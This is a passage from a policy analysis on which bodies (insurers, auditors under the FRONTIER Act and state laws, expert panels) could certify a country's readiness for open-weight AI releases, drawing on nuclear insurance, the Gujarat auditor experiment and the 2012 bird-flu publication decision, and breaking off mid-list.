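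Insured losses can be a very poor measure of harm. WannaCry, one of those 2017 attacks, disrupted NHS hospitals but cost insurers only $60 million.

### The nuclear liability scheme

Insurers have done much better at nuclear plants. In the industry's early days they offered no cover at all, and the US government intervened with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act pairs private insurance with shared and public money:

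1. Each operator of a large reactor must buy as much private cover as the market offers, which was $500 million per site in 2024.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which makes a pool of roughly $16 billion.
3. The Act limits the industry's liability to that total, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses.

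Since the owners pay for one another's accidents, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. The insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants regularly, and adjusts premiums based on what they find. But the NRC, not the insurer, decides whether emergency readiness is adequate.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Trout would copy parts of the nuclear insurance scheme by requiring a few leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes for perhaps $2 billion or more each. The policies could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual price of 6 to 10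 per cent of the limit, or $18–30 million for a $300 million policy. Ordinary cyber cover costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. Trout expects no ordinary insurer to sell cover much above $500 million, so developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer that they own together, or the government would have to make insurers pool the risk.

Critics doubt that the model would transfer to AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much insurance each level of severity needs. A liability cap also removes a developer's financial reason to prevent harm above the cap. Trout accepts that drawback, assuming that a high enough cap would have little effect on safety spending. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require tests, audits and incident reports before harm occurs.

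Open weights fit the scheme worse than closed models do. A nuclear accident happens at a known plant with a licensed owner, and inspectors can return afterward, but an attack made with an altered model may leave no proof of which developer should pay. The shared pool would also need every major developer in it, but contributions required by a US law would be hard to collect from the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models. Trout's mandate covers only developers at the frontier, so it might miss open-weight models that are several months behind. If closed developers owned the mutual, they would be judging the releases of competitors whose free models take their customers.

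US terrorism insurance may be a better precedent, because its policyholders are potential victims and nobody has to trace a developer. As AI Frontiers explains, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and pay the first part of any claims, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. The Treasury can later recover money through a surcharge on commercial premiums. When the Treasury asked how the programme should treat cyber losses, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, replied that one flaw found by AI could hit thousands of organisations at once and that the market was unlikely to solve this alone (FDD, 2026). Such a scheme could pay victims after a release, but insurers would have little reason to estimate the losses the government had agreed to cover.

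### What an insurer could certify

An insurer could promise to pay a named hospital up to $5 million after an intrusion in the next 12 months, provided the hospital keeps offline backups. That promise has a fixed term and is backed by money, but it covers only one organisation's exposure. It does not show that even this hospital is well defended, because an insurer can accept a weak client at a higher premium.

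Even thousands of such policies together would not show whether the country is ready, because insured organisations are probably better protected than the rest. Insurers turn away some of the worst-defended applicants, and many small organisations never apply. Claims records could still help a certifier by showing how long clients took to restore their systems. But Schwarcz and Wolff warn that insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident data, in case people suing their clients obtain it.

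Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used such bonds to cover earthquake risk. A government could in principle issue one for the whole country that pays out if serious intrusions exceed 40 in a year, and the interest investors demanded would reflect their view of the country's defences. But they would have the same poor data as everyone else, and a criminal who had bet against the bond could profit by attacking hospitals.

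Insurers also have reasons to be too lenient. Insurers competing in a new market may charge too little in order to win customers and collect data. DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) reports that when Lloyd's imposed its state-attack exclusions, some syndicates thought them uncompetitive because rivals elsewhere did not have to follow them. AIUC earns money when it approves a client, although it also pays if the client's agent fails. Politicians may want leniency too. Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes government measures to make insurance "an accelerator, not a brake" on the use of AI, an aim that could conflict with refusing cover.

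A refusal is not good evidence of danger either, because insurers often leave a market when they cannot estimate a risk at all.

Policy limits distort an insurer's judgment most, because they cap the losses it has to consider. According to Hindustan Times, AI companies buy specialist policies partly to reassure regulators and investors, and even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and an insurer sells the developer $50 million of cover for $1 million a year. The insurer would pay out $500,000 a year on average, so the policy is profitable. The expected harm is $100 million a year, and 99.5 per cent of it would fall on people outside the contract.

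## Could standards bodies and private auditors do it?

Private auditors, unlike insurers, check clients against criteria that someone else wrote. Governments already rely on them to check company accounts, lifts and factory emissions, partly because private firms can pay market salaries and visit more sites than an agency could. US lawmakers now want to use them for AI developers. Auditors could measure much of what a readiness certificate needs, but current standards and laws direct them to examine the developer's conduct, and the developer usually pays them.

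### From a written standard to a certificate

In certification, a standards body normally writes the criteria, and an accreditor checks that auditing firms are competent and impartial. An auditing firm then examines a client and issues a certificate if the client meets the criteria.

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, works this way. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that the auditing firm Schellman had certified the company against the standard. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US accreditor, had approved Schellman for the work, and ISO did not examine Anthropic.

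ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system. A company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct faults. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies, but the company makes that assessment itself, and the auditor checks that it has a sound process and follows it. A developer could follow the process, decide that publishing a model's weights was an acceptable risk, and keep its certificate. The certificate also doesn't depend on defenses outside the company, such as whether DNA suppliers screen orders.

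The European drafts carry more legal weight. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act. The drafts, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing, cover topics such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, rely on the Code of Practice instead. Neither the drafts nor the Code gives an auditor a test for a country's defences.

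### Standards take longer than models

The European Commission formally asked for the AI Act standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The first draft reached public comment in October 2025. That month the two bodies agreed to skip some of their usual steps to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Even on that timetable, the work would have taken about 43 months.

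Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so they could have caught up at least six times while the committees worked. Z.ai took about two months to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. A standard that specified which score counts as dangerous would probably be out of date before an auditor could use it.

Standards bodies are slow because they work by consensus among companies, governments and other interested groups, which makes the result easier to accept. Speeding up the process might also give large companies more influence, because they can afford to send more people to the meetings.

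Methods of measurement go out of date more slowly than thresholds. A standard could define what counts as an internet-facing hospital system, when to start timing a patch, and how to draw a fair sample, and these definitions would apply whichever model attackers use. Existing standards for defenders include ISO 22301, which covers plans for keeping an organisation running through a disruption, and ISO 20688-2, which includes the screening of orders for synthetic genes. A certifier could count how many hospitals or suppliers are certified to these standards, as a supplement to drills and disguised orders.

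### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed auditors

The most detailed plan for auditing AI developers is a U.S. House bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four other sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill places greater duties on larger developers.

| Developer | Threshold | Outside check |
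|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

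The annual audit checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must show that it is competent but doesn't need a licence.

The licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), would have to judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, and report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months. An under secretary in that department would license IVOs after reviewing their methods, their staff's qualifications and their independence from the AI industry.

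An IVO could lose its licence if a developer it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the fault and recommended adequate corrections, which the developer then ignored. That gives it a reason to document problems. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt them. However, an IVO protected this heavily would risk far less than an insurer does when it misjudges a client.

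The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This comes close to a test of societal readiness, because the probability that an open-weight model contributes to more than 50 deaths depends partly on whether DNA suppliers screen orders and hospitals can cope. An IVO would therefore have to assume something about those defences. It could not demand hospitals' records to check, because its right of access covers only the developer's records, staff and systems. It would also have to weigh the model's benefits, which a readiness finding leaves out.

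#### How far the bill reaches open weights

Publishing weights counts as deployment under the bill, because it lets other people use, modify and copy the model. The audit provisions make no exception for open-weight developers, but the computing threshold, like the one in the earlier House draft, would probably exclude every Chinese model released so far. The under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, even though cheaper training keeps bringing dangerous skills to smaller models. An American company that specialised in open weights could exceed the threshold but earn too little to need an IVO.

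Audits could also come too late, because a developer could publish its report on a new model on the day of release, and no audit provision requires it to wait for an IVO. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. For an open-weight model, such an order would help only if it came before the weights were published.

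The Secretary would have to lift an order once the risk had passed. Defenders could end the risk by fixing the flaws that the model exploits, so the Secretary would need evidence of those fixes. The bill does not require IVOs to supply that evidence.

#### The missing methods

Auditors also lack agreed methods. In annotations for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan objects that the third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint rely on methods that "do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act handles this by letting each IVO propose its own benchmarks, subject to minimum rules and the under secretary's approval. That would allow auditors to experiment, which is useful in a young field, but it could also let a developer choose the IVO whose tests it expected to pass.

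Licensing depends on a competent licensor. A LessWrong essay argues in its title that *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill's developer fees would cover only the cost of registering developers, so the money to examine IVOs would have to come from elsewhere. CAISI, the obvious source of technical help, is short of staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This would also make auditing harder, because employees often know which records are misleading.

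*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The revision would also leave stronger state laws in force, whereas the July version would bar states from imposing new duties of the same kind. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, four short of the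 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

### State laws and the White House accord

California has gone furthest in regulating auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a voluntary scheme in which the state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs, according to a California State Senate press release. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct "covered" audits, which examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

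No developer has to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can help a company limit its legal liability, which may persuade some to pay for one. The independence rules bar an auditor from reviewing its own earlier work and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. The auditor must also keep its reports for at least ten years.

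California lawmakers, however, removed much of the state's role in setting standards for auditors. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write those standards, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments of 24 August deleted the commission and the instructions to develop standards, a change that the software trade group BSA welcomed. Auditors must refer to existing standards, such as those of ISO and NIST, and SB 813 provides for working groups on safety standards. The state can therefore check an auditor's independence more easily than it can define a safe model.

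Newsom then ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". An on-site IVO could see a model before its weights were public.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, but it does not license the auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with the federal proposal's licensing system, and reports that Virginia chose to study IVOs, though earlier versions of its bill would have licensed them. According to Broadband Breakfast, Anthropic and OpenAI helped negotiate the Illinois law. Their knowledge may have made its duties more workable, but they also helped define how outsiders will judge them.

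The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have published model weights, so the signatories include some open-weight developers, but no Chinese company signed.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who approves the auditors | What they check | Who pays | Open-weight developers |
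|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Commerce Department, for IVOs only | Compliance with the developer's framework; for the largest, whether safeguards are adequate | The developer | Covered above the computing and spending thresholds |
| California SB 813 | Law, effective January 2027 | Government Operations Agency | AI systems and models | Whoever hires the IVO | Only if they volunteer |
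| California AB 1405 | Law, register due by 2029 | The same agency registers them | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whoever hires the auditor | Only if they volunteer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Nobody | Compliance with frontier-AI safeguards | Presumably the developer | Large developers above 10^26 operations |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No law provides for licensing | Internal controls | Presumably the company | Signatories only |

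Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the California sponsors, called outside auditors essential to keeping AI safe for "our communities and critical infrastructure", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Under all five measures, though, auditors examine the AI company, not infrastructure operators such as water utilities.

### Sending the auditor to the hospital

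Lawmakers would have to change several things before an auditor could judge a country's defences. The auditor would need criteria for the defenders, such as the share of hospitals that must be able to restore their records within a day. A government or regulator would have to set that share, because setting it means deciding how much harm the public should accept. A private firm can measure whether 90 per cent of hospitals meet the standard, but it has no special authority to decide that 90 per cent is enough.

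The auditor would also need a legal right to inspect organisations that never hired it, because an AI developer can give access to its own records but not to a bank's. Many hospitals and DNA suppliers would hesitate to show their weaknesses to a firm working for an AI company, so it would be better for a public body with its own powers of access to hire the auditor. The law would have to keep the results confidential too, since attackers could exploit them.

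Auditors are used to working from samples, which would make the job more manageable. In a country with 6,000 hospitals, a random sample of about 360 would estimate the share with working backups to within five percentage points, 19 times out of 20. A large auditing firm could make that many visits, though an AI safety institute could not.

A sample is much worse at finding the weakest hospitals. If 60 of the 6,000 had a severe fault, auditors would expect to visit only three or four of them, while attackers could scan for all 60. Auditors would need to add targeted checks on hospitals with old equipment or few security staff, and report those results separately so they didn't distort the average.

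No single firm has all the necessary skills. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the whole report, and a readiness auditor could hire penetration testers and virologists in the same way. It would still be difficult to assign responsibility for repairs. A developer can correct the faults that its auditor finds, but an auditor of a country would find thousands of faults with thousands of different owners, many of whom could not afford the repairs.

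### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Even with those powers, an auditor might say what its client wanted to hear. The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

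They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to the new rules for two years. The other plants kept the old system. The experiment changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- **Assignment:** the researchers allocated auditors to plants at random.
- **Payment:** auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurement.
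- **Checking:** independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat tests.

The old system mostly gave false reassurance. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat tests found that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if the measurements were honest.

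Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditing firms behaved differently depending on which rules applied, so replacing dishonest firms can't explain the improvement. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, because they faced the most risk from the regulator once it received accurate readings.

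The experiment has limits as evidence about AI. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat tests together, so they could not show how much each contributed. The auditors measured smoke and waste water, and a second engineer could repeat those readings. AI developers are far more visible than a textile factory in Surat, and a firm caught approving an unsafe model might lose all its clients. But the Gujarat auditors could also lose their licences, and most of them still gave false reports when the plants paid them.

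### Which remedies would carry over

Central payment would be easiest to apply to AI. A government could charge developers a levy and hire the auditors itself, much as FEMA charges nuclear operators for its work on emergency plans. The FRONTIER Act bans fees that depend on the result but lets the developer choose the auditor, so an auditor paid a flat fee still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

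That pressure would be strong in a small market. If three licensed firms divided five developers as evenly as possible, two firms would have two clients each and the third would have one, so losing a client would cost a firm half or all of its IVO income. Random assignment would prevent developers from threatening to switch firms, but with only three firms, a developer would often get the same auditor again. Congress appears to expect some trouble with independence, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry.

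Random assignment would work better for a readiness audit, because a public body could allocate hospitals, banks and waterworks among dozens of inspection firms and have enough sites to compare the firms. If one firm passed 95 per cent of its hospitals and the others passed about 70 per cent of theirs, the certifier would know to repeat the first firm's inspections.

The FRONTIER Act partly provides for repeat testing by letting the under secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. A second IVO could rerun a capability test on the same weights. It would have more trouble rechecking an annual compliance audit, because the developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying. To recheck defences, a second team could scan the same machines or place another disguised DNA order, but it would have to do so before the defenders changed anything.

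Paying auditors for accuracy requires a true value to check their answers against. A certifier could pay a bonus for patching figures that a second scan confirms. It could not do that for an estimate that a release would cause 5 to 40 extra intrusions a year, because the true number would be known only after the release, if ever. Auditors' incentives are therefore easier to fix for measurements than for judging whether society is ready, which is the certificate's purpose.

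Accurate readings reduced pollution in Gujarat because the plants could cut their emissions and the regulator could punish those that didn't, but a hospital with no working backups may need money and staff more than a penalty. If the levy on developers also paid for repairs, a bad audit would lead to better defences, but developers would then have a financial reason to dispute the faults auditors found.

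## Could an expert or multistakeholder panel do it?

An auditor has no authority to decide how many hospitals need working backups. Governments often give such questions to a panel that can bring together virologists, network engineers and hospital managers, who rarely work for the same agency.

Panels come in two kinds. Governments choose the members of a scientific panel for their expertise and ask them to assess evidence. Members of a stakeholder panel represent people with something to gain or lose, and are expected to argue for their own side. The EU's AI Act sets up both. Members of its scientific panel must be independent of AI developers, and its advisory forum must balance industry, start-ups, civil society and academia.

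### Why "sufficient" takes both

The specimen certificate for the invented Country A gave an estimate of 5 to 40 additional serious intrusions a year. Scientists could test the assumptions behind that range and perhaps narrow it, but they could not establish from the evidence that 40 intrusions are too many, because that depends on how much harm people are willing to bear.

Suppose scientists agree that a model's release would cause an estimated 20 extra intrusions a year, and nine stakeholders each name the most they would accept. The hospitals and a patients' group say 5, the water companies and banks 10, and the police 15. The universities say 25, a software trade body 30, volunteer programmers 40 and an AI developer 60. The panel votes five to four that society is not ready. If a second developer took the police's seat, the panel would vote five to four that society is ready on the same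 evidence, so whoever allots the seats can decide the result.

Panel members also weigh benefits when they vote, although a certifier is supposed to leave those to whoever authorises the release. Volunteer programmers would accept more intrusions partly because they expect to use the model. A stakeholder panel should therefore publish its limit separately from the scientists' estimate, so that readers can see which one decided the result.

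### A proposal from 2023

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too risky to publish at first, but might become safe to publish as society grew more resilient. They wanted technical experts, open-source communities, policymakers and civil society to write release standards together. Their list of possible hosts for this work included NIST, ISO and IEC, the Partnership on AI (a non-profit founded by technology companies) and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group).

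The standards that Seger and colleagues proposed would specify which parts of a model a developer could safely release, based on what each combination of parts lets other people do. They did not assign anyone to measure society's resilience, although their first recommendation depends on it.

They also suggested citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot to reflect the wider population. The lottery would stop anyone from deciding the result by choosing who gets a seat, but the members would need scientists to explain the evidence. Meta had already run a near-global exercise of this kind, but a company that convenes its own assembly picks the question and can ignore the answer.

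Some of the suggested bodies did act. In October 2023 the Partnership on AI published guidance advising developers of the most advanced models to begin with staged or restricted access. In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI, but it sets no safety test.

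No common standard emerged. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that one company could consider a model too dangerous to publish while another published a similar one with little testing. They proposed that AI safety institutes, specialists and international bodies define the thresholds, and that governments invest in resilience. Under this proposal, the people who set the thresholds would not be the people who know whether the defences are working.

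### Three scientific panels

Scientific panels have made more progress. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published its first report in July. Its members come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* began at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments agreed to build a shared account of the evidence. The EU's scientific panel advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities.

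| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts with three-year terms | Over 100 contributors; 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser | Up to 60 experts with renewable two-year terms |
| Mandate | Assess research on AI outside the military domain, without prescribing policy | Summarise evidence on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Advise enforcers and warn them of systemic risks |
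| Support | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; UN staff | UK government | European Commission |
| Output | Annual report and shorter briefs | Regular reports and shorter updates | Advice and formal alerts |

The UN panel judged that developers have "almost none" of the ability to limit misuse once they publish a model's weights, and that even the stronger controls on closed models are currently insufficient. It also listed advantages of open models. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, the developer cannot cut them off, and developers in poorer countries have adapted open models for crop forecasts and medical imaging.

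The panel found poorer countries more exposed to misuse because they have less capacity to limit the damage. It described the gap between defensive readiness and potential misuse as a main concern of policymakers, but did not measure the gap. Its examples of future briefs include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. None is specifically about open weights or the state of defences, though the list is not final.

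According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found misuse of open-weight models especially hard to prevent and trace. The report called for stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-made content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. But a panel cannot responsibly declare these measures sufficient without better evidence of how much harm they prevent.

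Agreement between the Safety Report and the UN panel is not independent confirmation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the report in support of several findings.

Of the three, only the EU panel can start a legal process. If it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate the developer. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

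Under this procedure, the panel can warn about a model but can't certify that society is ready for it. If the panel sends no alert, its members may be satisfied, busy or unaware of the model. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish an alert, so the public might not know about one. The panel would also have to act quickly for an alert to come before a model's release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 11 days before its weights became public.

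### How a US board judged two bird-flu papers

A scientific panel has had to judge a release that nobody could undo. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of the patients known to have caught it had died.

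Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on research that others could misuse, whether the journals should publish the papers.

In December 2011 the government announced that the board had unanimously recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back. In February the WHO convened 22 people in Geneva, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. Most were flu specialists. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

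The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It considered revised papers, heard from both researchers and received a classified briefing. This time all 18 voting members supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 that Fouchier should publish his data, methods and conclusions after further revision. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June.

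Several things had changed since December:

- Fouchier's revised paper made it clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, and that it spread less easily than many people had feared.
- The board heard that laboratories monitoring bird flu could look for the dangerous mutations if they knew what they were.
- Officials had found no workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health agencies that needed them. A censored paper would therefore have kept those details from defenders too.

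Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the board. He wrote that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got, and that the classified briefing was badly incomplete. He thought the meeting was meant more to get the government out of a difficult position than to weigh the risks. NIH officials defended the process, but their position was awkward because NIH had also funded both studies.

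The board could change its mind because its first answer was to wait. If it had approved publication in December and discovered in March that the virus was deadlier than the papers suggested, its second vote would have been useless. This favours making "not ready" the default when a panel is unsure about open weights. Waiting still has drawbacks, especially for defenders who have no substitute for the model.

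The two unanimous votes also show that agreement may prove little. The members had all read the same unclear manuscripts in December, so they could all have misunderstood them in the same way. An AI panel that relied on one developer's test results would have the same weakness, however many experts sat on it.

The board considered what the viruses could do and how valuable publication would be. It didn't establish how many laboratories could test for the mutations or how quickly manufacturers could make a vaccine. The months of delay led to clearer papers and a new US policy on overseeing such research, but no finding that defences against a pandemic had improved. Nobody is known to have caused an outbreak with the published methods, but this is weak evidence that the board was right, since very few people would have had both the skill and the wish to try.

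Unlike the board, an AI panel could recommend a defender-first window instead of keeping the model from everyone who needs it.

### Who pays, and who gets a seat?

The UN panel's donors are three governments and a foundation, with no developers among them. The panel's staff wrote that it could not have done its work without them, so a government that disliked a finding could hurt the panel by withdrawing its money. The UK government runs the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* and maintains that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 edition. The report's writers did consider comments from industry, which is a reasonable way to catch errors as long as readers can see what changed as a result.

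Company influence would be harder to avoid in the Frontier Model Forum, because developers founded it and are its members. Seger and colleagues noted in 2023 that its participants had generally not published their most advanced models. A strict release standard would affect those companies little and might hold back their open-weight competitors. Seger and colleagues warned more generally that companies could use safety as an excuse to gain a commercial advantage. Developers of open models have the opposite incentive, so a stakeholder panel would need both kinds of developers, along with potential victims of the attacks.

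Members' careers could also affect their judgement. The United Nations (2026) presented the UN panel's members as independent of any government, company or institution, and they have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. But Silvio Savarese has been chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, and Jian Wang founded the cloud business of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Members could keep their promise and still be influenced by shareholdings or loyalty to former colleagues.

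Excluding everyone with such a background would remove many of the people who know how companies train and test models. The EU's rule on independence from developers is stricter, so its panel may have to rely more on what companies disclose. A compromise would be to let industry scientists give evidence and answer questions but not vote. Fouchier and Kawaoka had that role at the NSABB's March meeting, but Osterholm still thought the choice of speakers had biased the result. A panel would therefore need to control its own agenda and invite critics.

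Developers should not pick the panel either. Seger and colleagues worried that developers would choose "friendly" assessors who share their view of the risks. Governments could appoint the members, but ministers would then choose the people who judge their own services.

### Evidence that members cannot see

Much of the intelligence on attackers is secret, and no government is likely to share it with the UN panel, whose members come from countries that spy on one another, including the United States, China and Russia. The General Assembly also confined the panel to non-military matters, so some state attacks on hospitals or power grids might fall outside its mandate.

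A national panel can solve part of this problem by giving its members security clearance, as the NSABB did. But members who disagree about secret evidence cannot fully explain their disagreement in public. Readers of a 12–6 vote would learn that a third of the experts objected, but might never learn the strongest reason. Members also depend on officials to choose which secrets they see. A panel could publish one estimate based on public evidence and another that includes the secret material, so that outsiders can at least see how much the secrets changed the answer.

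### Consensus and the speed of releases

The UN panel worked quickly by international standards. Its members first met in March 2026, held more than 60 online meetings and published their report on 1 July. According to The National, co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus. No member had to endorse every point.

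Even so, part of the report was soon out of date. The panel described models that had solved 83.1 per cent of the tasks on CyberGym, and noted that developers were limiting access to them because the stakes were so high. Within 55 days of the report, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which scored slightly higher on the same test, according to its developer, Z.ai. GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models on harder tests.

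The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its next annual report for May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. That ten-month wait is longer than open-weight models have recently taken to catch up on cyber tasks. Shorter briefs could help. The International AI Safety Report has already issued interim updates, including one in November 2025 that put the general lag of open-weight models at less than a year.

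A stricter consensus rule would slow a certifier further. If a certificate needed the agreement of all 40 members, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting, it would pass only 13 per cent of the time (0.95^40), even when nearly everyone thought society was ready. Under a simple majority rule it would almost always pass, but a certificate that 19 members considered dangerous could also pass. The NSABB's vote on Fouchier's paper would have met a two-thirds rule exactly and failed a three-quarters rule.

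A consensus rule protects the public from a hasty declaration that society is ready, but it could also let a few members block a warning that most of their colleagues support. A panel could require a large majority for "ready" and far fewer votes for "not ready". Developers would object that a minority could then hold up any release, and they would have a point if objectors did not have to state which defence was inadequate and what measurement would change their minds.

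## How could the work be divided, and would the result bind anyone?

No candidate could write a whole readiness certificate, but each could supply part of one. A government could assign each part to the body that knows the subject and leave the release decision to an official who is accountable for it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, similarly separates evaluating the evidence from acting on it. NTIA declined to recommend restrictions in the report, but it wanted the government to set criteria for which models need testing before developers publish the weights.

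### Five steps from test to decision

1. **Capability finding.** An AI safety institute tests the model before publication, including versions without safeguards. It reports what the model adds to the best open model already available, and how soon attackers could get a substitute.
2. **Domain findings.** The agencies for cyber, health, payments and infrastructure each compare measured defences with a minimum that ministers set beforehand on the advice of a stakeholder panel. Auditors hired by the agencies collect the samples, and insurers supply claims records. Each agency answers "ready", "not ready" or "unknown".
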